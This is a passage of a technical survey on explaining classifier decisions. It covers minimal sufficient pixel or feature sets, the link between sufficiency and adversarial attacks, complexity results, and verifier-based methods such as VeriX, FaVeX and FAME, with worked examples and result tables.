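A mask chosen without regard to the image can't leak anything. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) recommends training with such masks for this reason, and the random fragments meet the same condition. Accuracy of 50% to 54% on them is five times the rate for guessing, so a few scattered pixels do contain real information about the class. On ImageNet, random pixels are nearly as good as chosen ones:

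| Inception v3 trained and tested on | First answer correct | Correct answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| full images (existing network) | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| chosen 10% of pixels | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| random 10% of pixels | 64.5% | 85.4% |

Most of the accuracy on ImageNet fragments therefore doesn't depend on choosing particular pixels.

The reverse test also supports the objection about unfamiliar inputs. When Carter and colleagues gave full images to the networks trained on chosen CIFAR-10 fragments, accuracy fell to between 21% and 42%. They attribute the drop to full images being very unlike those networks' training data. The same reasoning applies to a network trained on full images that has to classify fragments.

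For text, Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be unsure about reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's accuracy on the reduced questions rose from 32% to 52%. One question that had previously been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?" The model could evidently answer normal questions well without being confident about meaningless fragments.

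Longpre and colleagues found that similar training may have a drawback, as average performance on 12 datasets from other sources fell by 2.7 points, though the effect varied widely. They also gave models reduced questions that another model had produced on a different dataset. On average, these recovered 47% of the performance lost when questions were cut to the same length at random. Some of the fragments therefore contain useful information that people don't recognise, so neither explanation covers all the results.

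Hase and colleagues suggest including randomly masked copies of the inputs, with their usual labels, in the original training. On six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to masking. The masked copies have to be included from the start, because retraining an existing model produces a different model to explain.

### Tests on newer models

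In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched 1,000 photographs for small sets of pixels that were sufficient for 15 ImageNet classifiers to output their original class. Their tool, ReX, covers different parts of an image to rank the pixels, then adds them to a blank image in that order until the classifier outputs the original class again. The average set ranged from 5% of the image for some of the largest models to 25% for an older Inception model. Different architectures used largely different pixels.

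Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. They also note that a model can only have a small set if it copes well with masked images, which would be a strength. Set size alone doesn't show whether a model is overfitting or coping well with masking.

The sizes are also only upper limits, because a better search might find smaller sets. ReX needed 24% of the image for Inception v3, while Carter and colleagues' gradient search needed 9% and met a stricter confidence test. The two teams used different images, and Carter and colleagues included only those the network classified confidently, which may explain part of the gap.

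The two studies also have conflicting results for misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones, and proposed that small sets contribute to errors. Kelly and colleagues found that sets for misclassified images were 2.6 percentage points larger. So set size is not yet a reliable sign that a classification is wrong.

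Researchers have also shortened the prompts of large language models. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports that removing the least important 20% of a prompt preserved performance for most models on four tasks. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) found that deleting parts of a prompt's worked examples can even improve results, although the remaining text may look unnatural.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) used delta debugging, a method programmers use to find the smallest input that triggers a bug, to shorten a 1,749-character set of worked examples that shows a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. The method removes large chunks first and moves to smaller ones when it can't remove any more large ones. It removed an average of 65% of the text without changing the output of six open-weight models, and could remove the most text with the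 largest models. Labels and formulas survived more often than the notes on how the examples were related.

The shortest prompts often failed on other models. With no randomness in its output, Qwen-2.5-32B reduced the text to about 63 tokens (words or parts of words), and the result worked on none of the other five models. With some randomness, it stopped at about 97 tokens, and that version worked on all five with an average accuracy of 93%.

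## What sufficiency requires when the other features can take any value

CEM and backward selection both test a set of features with every other feature at its baseline. A set that passes could still fail if the other features took different values. Sufficiency in the formal sense requires the set to pass for every combination of values the other features can take.

### One completion or all of them

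Let x0 be the input, c its class and S a set of its features, which every completion of S keeps at their values in x0. The two standards are:

- baseline sufficiency: the completion of S with every other feature at its baseline gets class c;
- sufficiency: every completion of S gets class c.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes two further versions of sufficiency that don't require the class to hold for every completion. One requires it to hold only for completions within a fixed distance of x0. The other draws completions at random and requires the class to hold with at least a chosen probability.

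A pertinent positive only has to meet the baseline standard. The six-feature classifier shows how far it can fall short of full sufficiency. The score is

3a + b + c − 3d − e − f − 0.5

and the input has only a, b and c present. Keeping a alone gives 2.5, so a passes the baseline test. If d then appears, the score falls to 3 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the class becomes B, so a is not sufficient. It does pass Weinbauer and colleagues' intermediate test, deletion sufficiency, because deletions can never bring in d.

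Fixing a as present and d as absent is enough to keep the input in class A. The worst completion removes b and c and adds e and f, which gives a score of 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, still in class A. Freeing either a or d would let the score drop to −2.5, so both must stay fixed, and {a, d} is a minimal sufficient set (AXp). A pertinent positive can't include the absence of d, because it consists of parts of the input that are present.

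The baseline test also doesn't distinguish {a} from {b}. Both pass, but 21 of the 32 completions of {a} are in class A, compared with 16 of 32 for {b}. With no features fixed, 26 of the 64 possible inputs are in class A, so fixing b as present raises the share only from 41% to 50%.

Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on which values the other features are allowed to take. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three numeric features. The classifier outputs 1 if x1 is between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the features can take any value, only all three together are sufficient. If the total change can be at most 1, fixing x1 is enough, because 4x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 can't exceed 3.

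One objection to the strict standard is that many completions could never occur. If a and d were mutually exclusive, like two blood groups, the input that showed {a} to be insufficient would be impossible, and {a} would be sufficient. Methods that allow every combination of values also account for such impossible inputs, which can make their explanations longer than necessary.

### A sufficient set leaves no room for an attack

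A set S is sufficient exactly when no attack confined to the features outside S succeeds. The proof takes two lines:

1. If S isn't sufficient, some completion of S gets another class, and the difference between that completion and x0 is a successful attack that leaves S alone.
2. If an attack that leaves S alone succeeds, it produces a completion of S with another class, so S isn't sufficient.

"Attack" here means any allowed change, however large or visible. Sufficiency requires that no successful attack exists, and an attack algorithm's failure to find one doesn't prove this.

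In CEM, a pertinent negative changes the class by adding absent features while leaving all the present ones in place, so it is a successful attack that leaves every pertinent positive unchanged. If an input has a pertinent negative, none of its pertinent positives is sufficient when the other features can take any value, and neither is the full set of its present features. Greyscale images can be an exception, because CEM may also brighten partly lit pixels, and some of those could belong to the pertinent positive. Dhurandhar and colleagues found a pertinent negative for every input they tested, so apart from that exception, their pertinent positives can be sufficient only in the baseline sense.

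Even together, the two explanations don't always guarantee the class. Suppose the classifier had a seventh feature, g, which is absent from the input and has a weight of −6. Adding g alone would change the class, so the pertinent negative would be {g}. But with a fixed as present and g fixed as absent, an attack could still change the class by adding d and deleting b and c.

Conversely, the features that a successful attack changes form a contrastive set, so the smallest contrastive set has as many features as the smallest successful attack, measured by L0. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove this in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, although they word their proposition as if it applied to each particular set. It does not in the six-feature example, where a two-feature attack exists but {b, c} is not contrastive, because deleting both features leaves the score at 2.5.

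### Why each kind of minimal set determines the other

The same link implies the hitting-set relation that Ignatiev and colleagues published in 2020, in which S is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set. If S contains no feature from some contrastive set, that whole set is free to change, and changing it can alter the class. If S contains at least one feature from every contrastive set, the features outside S can't include a complete contrastive set, so no attack on them succeeds.

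The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive sets. Similarly, the contrastive sets are exactly the hitting sets of the sufficient sets. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that both statements still hold when changes must stay within a fixed distance of the original input.

The six-feature classifier is simple enough that we can list every set of features. The score starts at 4.5. Changing a or d lowers it by 3, and changing any other feature lowers it by 1, so all six changes together lower it by 10. A set is contrastive if changing its members can lower the score by at least 5 together. It is sufficient if changing the features outside it can lower the score by at most 4, so its members must account for at least 6 of that 10.

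| Kind of set | Members | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal contrastive (CXp) | a and d; or either of them with any two of b, c, e and f | 13 |
| Minimal sufficient (AXp) | a and d; or either of them with any three of b, c, e and f | 9 |

The set {a, d} hits all 13 contrastive sets, since each contains a or d. It is minimal because a alone misses {d, e, f} and d alone misses {a, b, c}. The set {a, b, c, e} also hits all 13, because every contrastive set without a contains two of b, c, e and f, and therefore at least one of b, c and e. Without e, it would miss {d, e, f}.

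The three class-changing searches returned {a, d}, {d, e, f} and {a, b, c}, which are all in the first row. The pertinent positives {a}, {b} and {c} are in neither row.

Minimal sets can differ in size, and the order in which features are tried can affect which one is found. Huang and Marques-Silva find an AXp by fixing every feature and then freeing them one at a time, fixing a feature again if an attack on the free features succeeds. If the procedure takes the six features in alphabetical order, it frees a and b and ends with the minimal set {c, d, e, f}. If it tries b, c, e and f first, it frees all four and ends with {a, d}, which is also minimal.

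This procedure works because a sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, since fewer completions remain. Baseline sufficiency doesn't have this property. Suppose d were also present in the input, which would then score 1.5 and still be in class A. Keeping a alone gives 2.5, keeping a and d gives −0.5, and keeping a, b and d gives 0.5, so the class goes from A to B and back to A as the kept set grows. This is why backward selection continues after the score falls below its threshold.

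### When the baseline test is enough

One run of the classifier can show whether S is sufficient if the baseline is the worst case. Suppose that raising a free feature never reduces the lead of class c over any other class, and that the baseline is the lowest value each free feature can take. We can then reach every completion of S from the baseline completion by only raising free features, which never reduces the lead. So if the classifier predicts c at the baseline, it predicts c for every completion.

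In the six-feature classifier, b and c meet this condition but d, e and f don't, because adding them lowers the score. Without those three features, {a}, {b} and {c} would each be sufficient.

Another option is to change the background. In the worst case for this classifier, any free features among a, b and c are always absent, and any among d, e and f are always present. Testing a set against that background checks every completion at once. However, the background is no longer a blank input, so the result doesn't show which features would be enough by themselves.

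*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) compares the two standards on a toy university admissions classifier. Its four inputs are whether an applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good enough grades. A "yes" on any of these can only help the applicant, which makes the classifier monotone. For an applicant with all four, work experience and good grades are enough for admission, because the estimated probability of admission is still 91% with the other two set to "no", above the threshold of 50%.

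Shih and colleagues prove that for monotone classifiers with yes-or-no features, the smallest sets that pass the one-background test are exactly the smallest sufficient sets. Larger minimal sufficient sets can also exist, and a search for the smallest set wouldn't report them. For example, the same applicant would also get in with work experience, a first application and a passed exam, whatever her grades.

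For a rejected applicant, the background has to be reversed, because no single baseline is the worst case for both decisions. Someone with none of the four qualifications is rejected anyway, so a background of "no" answers would produce an empty explanation. Shih and colleagues instead set the remaining features to "yes". One rejected applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades. Even with the first two features at their best, the estimated probability of admission is 26%, so the exam and the grades are sufficient for the rejection.

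The gap can be large when a classifier isn't monotone. Shih and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicts the party of a US congressman from 16 yes-or-no votes, with 91% accuracy. It correctly labelled one congressman with seven yes votes as a Republican. Three of those yes votes are enough to keep the label if all the other votes become "no". Keeping the label whatever the other votes are takes at least nine votes, for example a set of four yes votes and five no votes. None of the classifier's decisions has a sufficient set of fewer than nine votes, which is a lot for a reader to take in.

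### How hard each question is

Computer scientists usually measure difficulty with yes-or-no questions. A question is easy in this sense if an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Here the problem consists of the classifier and the input. Three questions matter for explanations, and each belongs to a different class of problems:

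- Can a change to at most k features alter the class? This is in NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The altered input is the proof, and one run of the classifier checks it.
- Is this particular set sufficient? This is in coNP, where every "no" has such a proof. A single completion with another class proves that the set isn't sufficient, but a "yes" has no obvious short proof.
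- Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? This is in Σ2p, which combines the other two. Someone who guesses the right set still has to show that it is sufficient, which is a coNP question.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers widely believe, but haven't proved, that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. They also believe that Σ2p-complete problems would remain hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly.

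In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard all three questions are to answer for several kinds of classifier with yes-or-no features, including perceptrons and ReLU networks. A perceptron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as the six-feature classifier does. A ReLU network has layers of units, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise.

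| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking one sufficient set | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

For a perceptron, sorting the features by how much each can lower the score solves both search problems. Altering the features at the top of the list changes the class, and fixing them guarantees that the class stays the same. In the six-feature example, a and d come first, so {a, d} is both the smallest change and the smallest sufficient set.

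Decision trees show most clearly why it is harder to find the fewest features that keep a class than the fewest that change it. Each leaf of the tree gives a class and is reached by a path of tests on features. Every leaf with a different class therefore has a list of features whose values would have to change for the input to reach it. The smallest change is the shortest of these lists, which is easy to find. A sufficient set has to keep the input from reaching any of these leaves, so it needs at least one feature from each list. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete even for a single tree.

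For ReLU networks, even the smallest change is hard to find, because a network can compute any logical formula. Barceló and colleagues prove this using vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of choosing the fewest points in a diagram so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Their proof uses a network with one feature per point that outputs 1 only if the chosen points cover every line. If the input starts with no points chosen, the smallest change that makes the output 1 solves the vertex cover problem.

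Bassan, Eliav and Gur extend the result for the smallest sufficient set to continuous features. A number with endless decimal places can't serve as a short proof, so they instead use a record of which units in the network are switched on as the proof. The network is linear once that record is fixed, so the proof can be checked by solving a linear program.

They also prove that finding the smallest set that passes the baseline test is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This puts the smallest pertinent positive, measured by its number of features, in the same complexity class as the smallest attack. For these networks, the complexity rises to Σ2p because the set must work for every completion, not because the goal switches from changing the predicted class to keeping it.

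Finding a set that is close to the smallest is also hard. With n features, the whole input is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty sufficient set. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that for the baseline version, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to guarantee a factor slightly better than this, n to the power 1 − ε for any positive ε. For sufficiency within a fixed distance, it is Σ2p-hard to guarantee a factor slightly below the square root of n.

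Class-changing searches are also hard to approximate. Artelt and colleagues study a loss that, like an attack's, is the sum of a penalty for missing the target output and a weighted penalty for the size of the change. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks with yes-or-no features can guarantee a loss within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. This is mainly because finding any input with the target output can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle.

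### Ensembles, additive models and semifactuals

Combining simple classifiers can make them as hard to explain as neural networks. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study models that combine the votes of several decision trees or linear classifiers. All three questions fall into the same complexity classes for these ensembles as for ReLU networks. Finding the smallest change and checking sufficiency are already hard with two linear classifiers, and finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ2p-complete with five.

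Tree ensembles are more manageable when the number of trees is fixed, because finding the smallest change and checking sufficiency then take polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient set is still NP-hard, as it is for one tree, but it avoids the full difficulty of Σ2p. The algorithm uses the hitting-set relation directly, first listing all the minimal contrastive sets and then looking for a smallest set that hits them all. Bassan, Amir and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter. However, the polynomial's exponent grows with the number of trees, so the guarantee is of little use for an ensemble of hundreds.

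Additive models apply a separate function to each feature and add the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that all three questions take polynomial time if each feature has a fixed, limited set of possible values, or if the functions are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The algorithm only needs the highest and lowest value of each function, and can then rank the features as it would for a perceptron.

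Finding those extremes becomes hard when the functions are neural networks or boosted trees and the features are continuous or have very many possible values. Finding the smallest change is then NP-complete, and checking sufficiency is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest sufficient set is at least as hard as checking sufficiency, but a polynomial-time algorithm could do it using a solver for NP problems, so it is probably easier than for an ordinary network. Grouping continuous values into a few bins, as many users of these models already do, makes the extremes easy to find.

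How hard it is to find a semifactual depends on the definition. Artelt and colleagues report that finding the largest change that keeps the class is NP-complete for ReLU networks and polynomial for perceptrons. The ReLU problem is in NP because one altered input proves that a change of a given size is possible. If a semifactual is defined as a smallest sufficient set, they list the problem as Σ2p-complete for ReLU networks. However, their printed formula for this second definition sets the other features to a default value and involves checking only that one input, so it describes the baseline problem, which is in NP. The Σ2p result applies to their description in words, which requires the outcome to stay the same whatever values the other features take.

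Excluding unrealistic completions can also make the problem harder. The same survey reports that if a ReLU network determines which inputs count as plausible, finding the smallest sufficient set becomes Σ2p-complete even for a perceptron. Finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete. A user may therefore get a shorter and more relevant explanation, but only through a much harder search.

Allowing a few exceptions has a drawback too, because it can make a minimal sufficient set harder to find. In a decision tree, finding one takes polynomial time, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof that the task becomes NP-hard if the set only has to keep the class with a chosen probability. Fixing one more feature can lower that probability, so freeing features one at a time no longer guarantees a minimal set. If d were present in the six-feature input, for example, fixing a alone would keep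 class A in 21 of 32 completions, but fixing both a and d would keep it in only 5 of 16.

*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) proves that verifying a sufficient set is PSPACE-complete for systems that respond to a continuing stream of events. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it includes everything in Σ2p.

All these results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to explain. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) argues that people too often take "NP-hard" to mean "impossible in practice". He points out that programs for checking logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables, although the problem they solve is NP-complete. Neural networks have been difficult for these programs. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva put the limit for explanations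 without a distance restriction at a few tens of ReLU units.

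## Testing sufficiency with attacks and with verifiers

A set of features is sufficient exactly when no attack on the other features succeeds. On a real network, the test that takes the least computation is therefore to fix the set at its observed values, attack all the other features and record the smallest perturbation that changes the class. A successful attack shows that the set is not sufficient, but a failed attack may simply have missed a perturbation that works. Ruling that out requires a verifier, a program that can prove that no change within a stated range alters the class.

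### Two measures from one attack

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) bases two measures on this test. An explanation divides the features into relevant and irrelevant ones. The first measure is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class when only the irrelevant features may change, and it should be large. The second is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class when only the relevant features may change, and it should be small.

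In the six-feature classifier, the input has a, b and c present and scores 4.5. A full change to a or d lowers the score by 3, and a full change to any other feature lowers it by 1. Suppose features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the size of a perturbation is its largest single entry (L∞). The two measures are then:

| Features called relevant | Smallest change to the others | Smallest change to the set itself |
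|---|---|---|
| a and d | none works | 0.75 |
| a | 0.64 | none works |
| b and c | 0.56 | none works |
| d, e and f | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The set {a, d} does best on both measures. The pertinent positive {a} fails the first, because an attack can raise d.

Neither measure needs a baseline, so black pixels can be as relevant as white ones, and a single set can contain both pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. The attack can also target a specific class. To explain why a handwritten 7 isn't a 9, the method of Hsieh and colleagues highlights the upper left, where extra white pixels would make the 7 look like a 9. To explain why the 7 isn't a 2, it highlights the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would turn the 7 into a 2.

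The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input along the gradient in small steps and returns it to the allowed region after each one. It holds the fixed features constant by resetting their perturbation to zero at every step.

Hsieh and colleagues also search for sets that score well. The simplest version repeatedly adds the feature that improves the measure most. This fails when features matter only in combination. For example, no single feature of the six-feature input can change the class, so a search for the easiest set to attack has no basis for choosing the first feature. Their main method therefore tests random groups of features, fits a linear regression to the results and adds the feature with the best average contribution.

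They compared this method with others on 100 inputs from each of three datasets. Each method ranked the features, and they computed both measures (using L2) for growing sets of top-ranked features. The table gives the areas under these curves for two of the datasets, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. SHAP scores features by their average contribution across many combinations.

| Method | Digits, others attacked (higher is better) | Digits, set attacked (lower is better) | Photographs, others attacked (higher is better) | Photographs, set attacked (lower is better) |
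|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Plain gradient | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 86.0 | 92.0 | 26.0 | 46.3 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 101.5 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 78.6 | 176.6 | 21.6 | 158.0 |
| Random order | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

The method's first place is unsurprising, since it optimises these measures directly. In a fairer test, which replaced features with random values in order of importance, the method came first in five of six comparisons. SHAP came first in the sixth, on photographs, though Hsieh and colleagues suspect it did so by picking out adversarial artefacts. The plain gradient does well for such a simple method, which they suggest is because it needs no baseline. But the attack also follows gradients, which may favour the plain gradient.

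### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, because a better attack might find a smaller one. A weak attack therefore makes a set look more sufficient than it is.

Suppose the features outside a proposed set are p and q, both 0 in the input, and the score is

0.5 − max(0, p + q − 1)

Setting both p and q to 1 gives a score of −0.5 and changes the class. But the score is flat around the input, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves. Random starting points solve this case, because the score is not flat for half of all possible values of p and q. In a network with hundreds of free features, the region that changes the class may be too small to find with any practical number of random starts.

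### How a verifier proves a set sufficient

A verifier computes limits on the network's scores that hold for every allowed input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features between 0 and 1. The input (0, 1, 1) scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To test whether the second and third features are sufficient, the verifier fixes them at 1 and lets the first vary. A unit that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ then has a value between 3 and 5. The verifier carries such ranges through the network and gets a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. The two ranges don't overlap, so no value of the first feature can change the class.

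In larger networks, the ranges are often wider than necessary because this method ignores the connections between units. If the ranges overlap, the class might change, or the ranges might be too loose. Many verifiers then split the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU unit on and one with it off, and compute tighter ranges for each. The number of cases can double with every split, so most verifiers have a time limit. A query can therefore end in a proof that the class cannot change, a counterexample that changes it, or a timeout.

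### The deletion loop

The deletion loop described earlier frees features one at a time and fixes a feature again if an attack on the free ones succeeds. It therefore needs a test that never misses a successful attack, and *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a verifier. Each query covers the next feature and all those already freed. The feature stays free if the verifier proves that the class cannot change, but the loop fixes it permanently if the verifier finds a counterexample.

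In their nine-feature example, the verifier finds a counterexample when the loop frees feature 4, 5 or 8, and proves that the class stays the same when the loop frees the others. The explanation is therefore {4, 5, 8}. The counterexample that made the loop keep each of these features also serves as a counterfactual explanation for that feature, with no extra computation.

The result is sufficient because the last "safe" answer covers all the free features together. It is also minimal. The loop kept feature 4 because some change to features 1 to 4 altered the class. Features 1 to 3 are still free at the end, so freeing feature 4 as well would allow that same change.

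A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one, and the order of the features affects which set the loop returns. These systems therefore try to choose a good order, usually starting with the features that seem to affect the output least. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, ran the loop on a small traffic-sign classifier and ended with an average of 737 features using VeriX's order and 352 using their own.

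Huang and Marques-Silva treat a timeout as if it were a counterexample and keep the feature. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features.

### Explanations restricted to a distance

Proving that a set of features is sufficient whatever values the other features take is impractical for most networks, so researchers usually restrict the claim to inputs within a distance ε of the original. Under L∞ distance, each of the other features can change by at most ε. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this as giving up global validity for a local guarantee that existing robustness tools can check.

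In the six-feature example, the score falls by at most ε times the total weight of the free features, where a and d have a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. The smallest sufficient sets are:

| ε | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | the empty set |
| 0.6 | {a} or {d} |
| 0.8 | {a, d} |
| 1 | {a, d} |

A set that is sufficient at one distance is also sufficient at any shorter distance, because fewer changes are allowed. The smallest sufficient set therefore never shrinks as ε grows, but the set that the deletion loop returns can shrink. If the loop takes the features in the order a, d, b, c, e, f, it returns {b, c, e, f} when ε is 0.7 and {d, e, f} when ε is 0.8. At 0.7 it can free both a and d, but it then cannot free any other feature.

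In this example, the number of minimal sufficient sets falls from 13 to 9 when ε increases from 0.8 to 1, although Huang and Marques-Silva also state that it never falls as ε grows.

An empty explanation means that no change within ε alters the class. VeriX advises using a larger ε in this case.

A distance-restricted explanation also differs from a pertinent positive. When ε is 0.6, fixing d is sufficient for class A, but an input with d at 0 and everything else blank belongs to class B. Conversely, b alone on a blank background keeps class A, but fixing b isn't sufficient at that ε. A verified explanation is guaranteed to be a pertinent positive only if ε is large enough to include the blank background.

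Huang and Marques-Silva tested the loop on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has 300 ReLU units, over ten times as many as earlier formal methods could handle. But it has only five input features, so an explanation takes five queries. Explanations took longer at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 0.05 because the verifier had to search a larger region.

### Shrinking the network

An image can require hundreds of queries, and each one is slow on a large network. Bassan and colleagues speed up the queries by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge units that behave similarly, such as units that always output a value close to 1, and add the possible error to the ranges. If a set is sufficient for the smaller network, it is provably sufficient for the original too.

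Features that are sufficient in the original network may not be provably sufficient in the merged one. In the three-feature example, fixing only the third feature is enough in the original network, but in the merged network the score ranges overlap, at 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. The program then looks for a counterexample and tests it on the original network. If that input doesn't change the original's class, the program undoes some of the merging. In the example, this narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the proof succeeds. In the experiments, the process starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% at each refinement.

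The tests used three image datasets and counted each pixel as one feature. The largest single change was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, where the network was less robust. The table shows how many pixels remained in the explanation at a time limit and how long the full process took.

| Images | Time limit | Pixels left, ordinary loop | Pixels left, with merging | Full time, ordinary loop | Full time, with merging |
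|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 | 3.5 min | 2 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 | 31 min | 20 min |
| Traffic signs | 10,000 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 | 6.5 h | 2.8 h |

Given enough time, both versions reach the same explanation, since they test the features in the same order.

Bassan and colleagues also used the verifier to check sets from two methods that offer no such proof: the backward selection of Carter and colleagues, and Anchors, which tests sets on random samples.

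| Sets that passed | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |

Most of the sets failed even though the other pixels could change by at most 1% of their range. Some of these sets may be sufficient, because the verifier uses approximate ranges and can fail to prove it. Still, the results suggest that passing a test against one background, or against random samples, is weak evidence about the worst case. Skipping the proof can also be slower. On digits, backward selection took 323 seconds per image, compared with 122 for the verified method.

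### Freeing many features at once

Another way to save time is to make fewer queries. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present VeriX+, which tries to free a large group of features with one query and splits the group in half if that fails. Together with a better feature order, this made explanations up to 38% smaller on traffic signs and cut the time by up to 90% on digits. They also report that the size of a verified explanation helps to detect misclassified images. The earlier studies of small pixel sets disagreed on that point, but those sets only had to be sufficient with the other pixels masked.

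A group of features has to be tested jointly. In the six-feature example with ε at 1, freeing either a or d alone is safe, but freeing both changes the class. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles this by bounding how much each feature can reduce the lead of the original class. It can free any group whose bounds add up to less than the lead. In the example, the lead is 4.5, and the bounds are 3 for a and d and 1 for each of the others. Freeing the features with the smallest bounds first frees b, c, e and f, whose bounds total 4, and leaves the smallest sufficient set, {a, d}.

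For a neural network, the costs are conservative estimates and can be far too high. FAME therefore limits how many features may change at once, frees what it can and recalculates the costs for the smaller region that remains. On four small networks, it was between 1.6 and 25 times as fast as VeriX+. Its explanations were smaller on three networks and larger on the fourth (333 features compared with 313). They aren't guaranteed to be minimal for the real network, because FAME can free a feature only if it can prove from approximate ranges that doing so is safe.

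Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a deeper network for CIFAR-10, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. The largest allowed change was 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image. A single round freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed an average of 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports a lower average, 241, for the complete procedure, even though that procedure's last step can only increase the number of freed pixels. The two averages probably cover different sets of images. With either average, more than half of the pixels stay in the explanation.

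### Keeping track of what the verifier couldn't settle

De Palma and colleagues ran their system, FaVeX, on much larger networks, where timeouts are common. The ordinary loop fixes a feature again after a timeout. FaVeX has a mode that instead leaves the feature free in later queries and records it as unresolved. Those queries cover a larger region, so counterexamples are easier to find. The final explanation contains both the features with counterexamples and the unresolved ones, which keeps it sufficient.

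They illustrate this with a nine-feature classifier of breast cancer data. The ordinary loop finds a counterexample for feature 6, proves that feature 8 can be freed, and times out on features 7 and 9. The new mode finds counterexamples for features 6, 8 and 9 and leaves only feature 7 unresolved. The result for feature 8 shows that a counterexample in the new mode is weaker evidence that a feature is needed, since it may also depend on changes to the unresolved features.

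The results for handwritten digits show how the time grows with the network:

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Pixels kept, of 784 | Time per image | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s | 100 |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s | 100 |
| Three-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min | 10 |
| Seven-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min | 3 |

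The first two rows use the ordinary definition and the last two use the new mode. On the largest network, the run with the ordinary definition took about four hours per digit and kept 452 pixels, but found no counterexamples for any of them. The run with the new mode kept five more pixels and found counterexamples for 207 of the pixels it kept.

These networks are large by the standards of formal explanation, but researchers had trained both convolutional networks to be easy to verify. An average over three images is also a rough estimate. On CIFAR-10, the largest network took almost two hours per image and kept 733 of the 1,024 pixels, too many for a person to read as an explanation.

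### When to attack and when to prove

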